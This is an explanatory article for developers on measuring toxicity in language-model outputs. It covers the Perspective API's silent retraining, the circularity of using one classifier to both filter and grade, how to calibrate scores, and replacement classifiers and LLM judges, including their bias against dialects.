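Chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst languages. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in all 11 languages, and a developer tests it on 100 texts in each. The best and worst results will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. With 1,000 texts per language, the expected gap falls to about four points.

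### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Most of the toxicity figures in this field come from Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. In a 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter pretraining data and 50 to measure online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other systems, and 18 critiqued it.

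Perspective became the standard partly because it was already widely used, and researchers could compare their results with earlier ones only if they used the same tool. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about such products.

Some of those faults come from defining a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave. Jigsaw's raters could apply the label if only one of these was true. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful, because Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

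The scoring model also changed while people were using it. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, offered no way to keep using an older version and didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts labelled toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, although the counts give 46%. Originally, 25,000 full sentences had scored 0.75 or more, but the rescored dataset had only 5,228 in that range.

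Retraining may well have made Perspective more accurate, but results from before and after it can't be compared directly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then less than a year old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd without any change to its text.

Methods for reducing toxicity had the same problem. Yang and colleagues compared their new method's scores with older methods' scores copied from the DExperts study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs, the new method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. The older methods' scores also fell, and the new method compared less well than before.

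Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. The simplest precaution for a developer is to score the same set of texts at every test, because any change in those scores means the classifier has changed.

### When the same tool filters and grades

A developer who filters training data with Perspective and then measures toxicity with Perspective has no independent check. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, the filter removes that text and the model learns to write less of it. The model's measured toxicity then falls, so the error counts as an improvement.

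Hartmann and colleagues trace this loop through datasets, training methods and benchmarks. Their criticism applies to Quark, which was both trained and evaluated with Perspective's scores. It also applies to Welbl and colleagues' automatic results for filtered data, but not to their human ratings or to their output filter, which used a separate classifier.

The review by Hartmann and colleagues wrongly lists DExperts among the methods that used Perspective's scores as training labels. Liu and colleagues trained both the expert and the anti-expert on comments that people had labelled. They used Perspective to grade the outputs and to select clean text for a rival method, further pretraining. If using Perspective for both selection and grading favoured either method, it favoured further pretraining, which still did worse. DExperts does have a weaker connection to Perspective, because Jigsaw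 supplied the labelled comments and Perspective had probably been trained on similar ones.

### Whether a score is a probability

Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, noting that Jigsaw had calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to the share of texts that people call toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that about 80% of users would object. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated.

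The best evidence against reading Perspective's scores as probabilities comes from *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the UK's 2017 election, spread evenly over Perspective's scale, and had five people label each one. If the scores were probabilities, about 500 of the tweets should have been toxic. The annotators labeled between 12 and 103 of them toxic. On the curve the researchers fitted to the majority votes, a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. Majority voting can't explain the gap, because it makes a toxic label more likely whenever most people would object.

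Much of the dispute disappears once the reference texts are specified. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. A score can be accurate there and far too high where toxic text is rare. If s is the score and r is the share of toxic text in the new setting, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the text is toxic = [s / (1 − s)] × [r / (1 − r)]

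This assumes that toxic and harmless texts each score as they did in the original dataset. The table converts the odds into probabilities.

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

If about a tenth of the election tweets were toxic, the formula would reproduce Vidgen and colleagues' result. That may be a coincidence, because strict annotators would also lower the figure. The last column may also explain why Welbl and colleagues found so many false alarms. As a model writes toxic text less often, a high score becomes less likely to be correct. Steering may make high scores even less reliable, because it removes the toxic text that classifiers recognise most easily.

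So the scores were calibrated, but to a mixture of texts that few models or websites resemble. A developer can recalibrate any classifier with Vidgen and colleagues' method, which is to sample texts evenly across the range of scores, have several people label them, and fit a curve to the labels. In their test, this cut the average squared error on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. Labelling more than about 1,000 texts added little.

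Recalibration doesn't improve how a classifier ranks texts, so it can't correct a bias against a dialect. A developer should fit the recalibration curve separately for the model before and after steering, because steering changes the share of toxic text.

### Replacing Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or test a new model on the same scale.

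Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer can run a new classifier on those texts to compare its scores with Perspective's. For new tests, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated classifier with public weights alongside them. Public weights let the developer keep the same version throughout the tests.

Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, is easy to run but isn't very independent of Perspective. It was trained on three of Jigsaw's datasets, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between its scores and Perspective's. The correlation between OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective was 0.72, though OpenAI's service scores different categories. Detoxify covers only seven languages, and according to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever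 the author's intent.

A simple classifier can work better than Perspective for this purpose. Welbl and colleagues' BERT filter agreed with human raters more closely than Perspective did for seven of the eight model versions they checked. But the filter was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it would be a poor independent check on a method trained on the same comments.

OpenAI's moderation service could recreate the problem of silent retraining, because a developer can't inspect its model and OpenAI can change which version the default name refers to. Guard models with public weights avoid this, but their results also depend on a written policy, and changing a sentence in it can change the results as much as changing the model. The developer should save the policy with the model version and threshold.

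A general-purpose language model can also be used to rate whether text is offensive. It can process the whole conversation and output reasons for its rating, which helps with quotations and sarcasm. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes checking whether the model's ratings match human ratings and stay consistent across languages and dialects.

Language models that judge offensiveness have a known weakness with dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models judged tweets in African American English more harshly than those in standard English, and that the difference grew when a model compared the two directly. It also found that telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse, but in Sap and colleagues' experiment, the same information made human annotators less likely to call a tweet offensive. A developer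 should therefore have the judge score each output separately, without a dialect label.

Reward models, which score replies during post-training, have a similar problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which they were about 4% less accurate on African American Language. Using the same reward model to train and grade an assistant would hide that error, just as using Perspective twice did.

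Running a large judge on every test output can be expensive, so a developer may want to train a small classifier on its verdicts. Jigsaw lists research showing that classifiers trained this way often have hidden drawbacks, especially greater bias related to identity. The small classifier needs its own check against human labels, even if the large judge has already been checked.

Until the end of December, a developer with older results can still score the same outputs with both Perspective and the replacement. A few thousand texts from the product would be better for comparing the two scales than any public archive, provided they include outputs from both the steered and the unsteered model.
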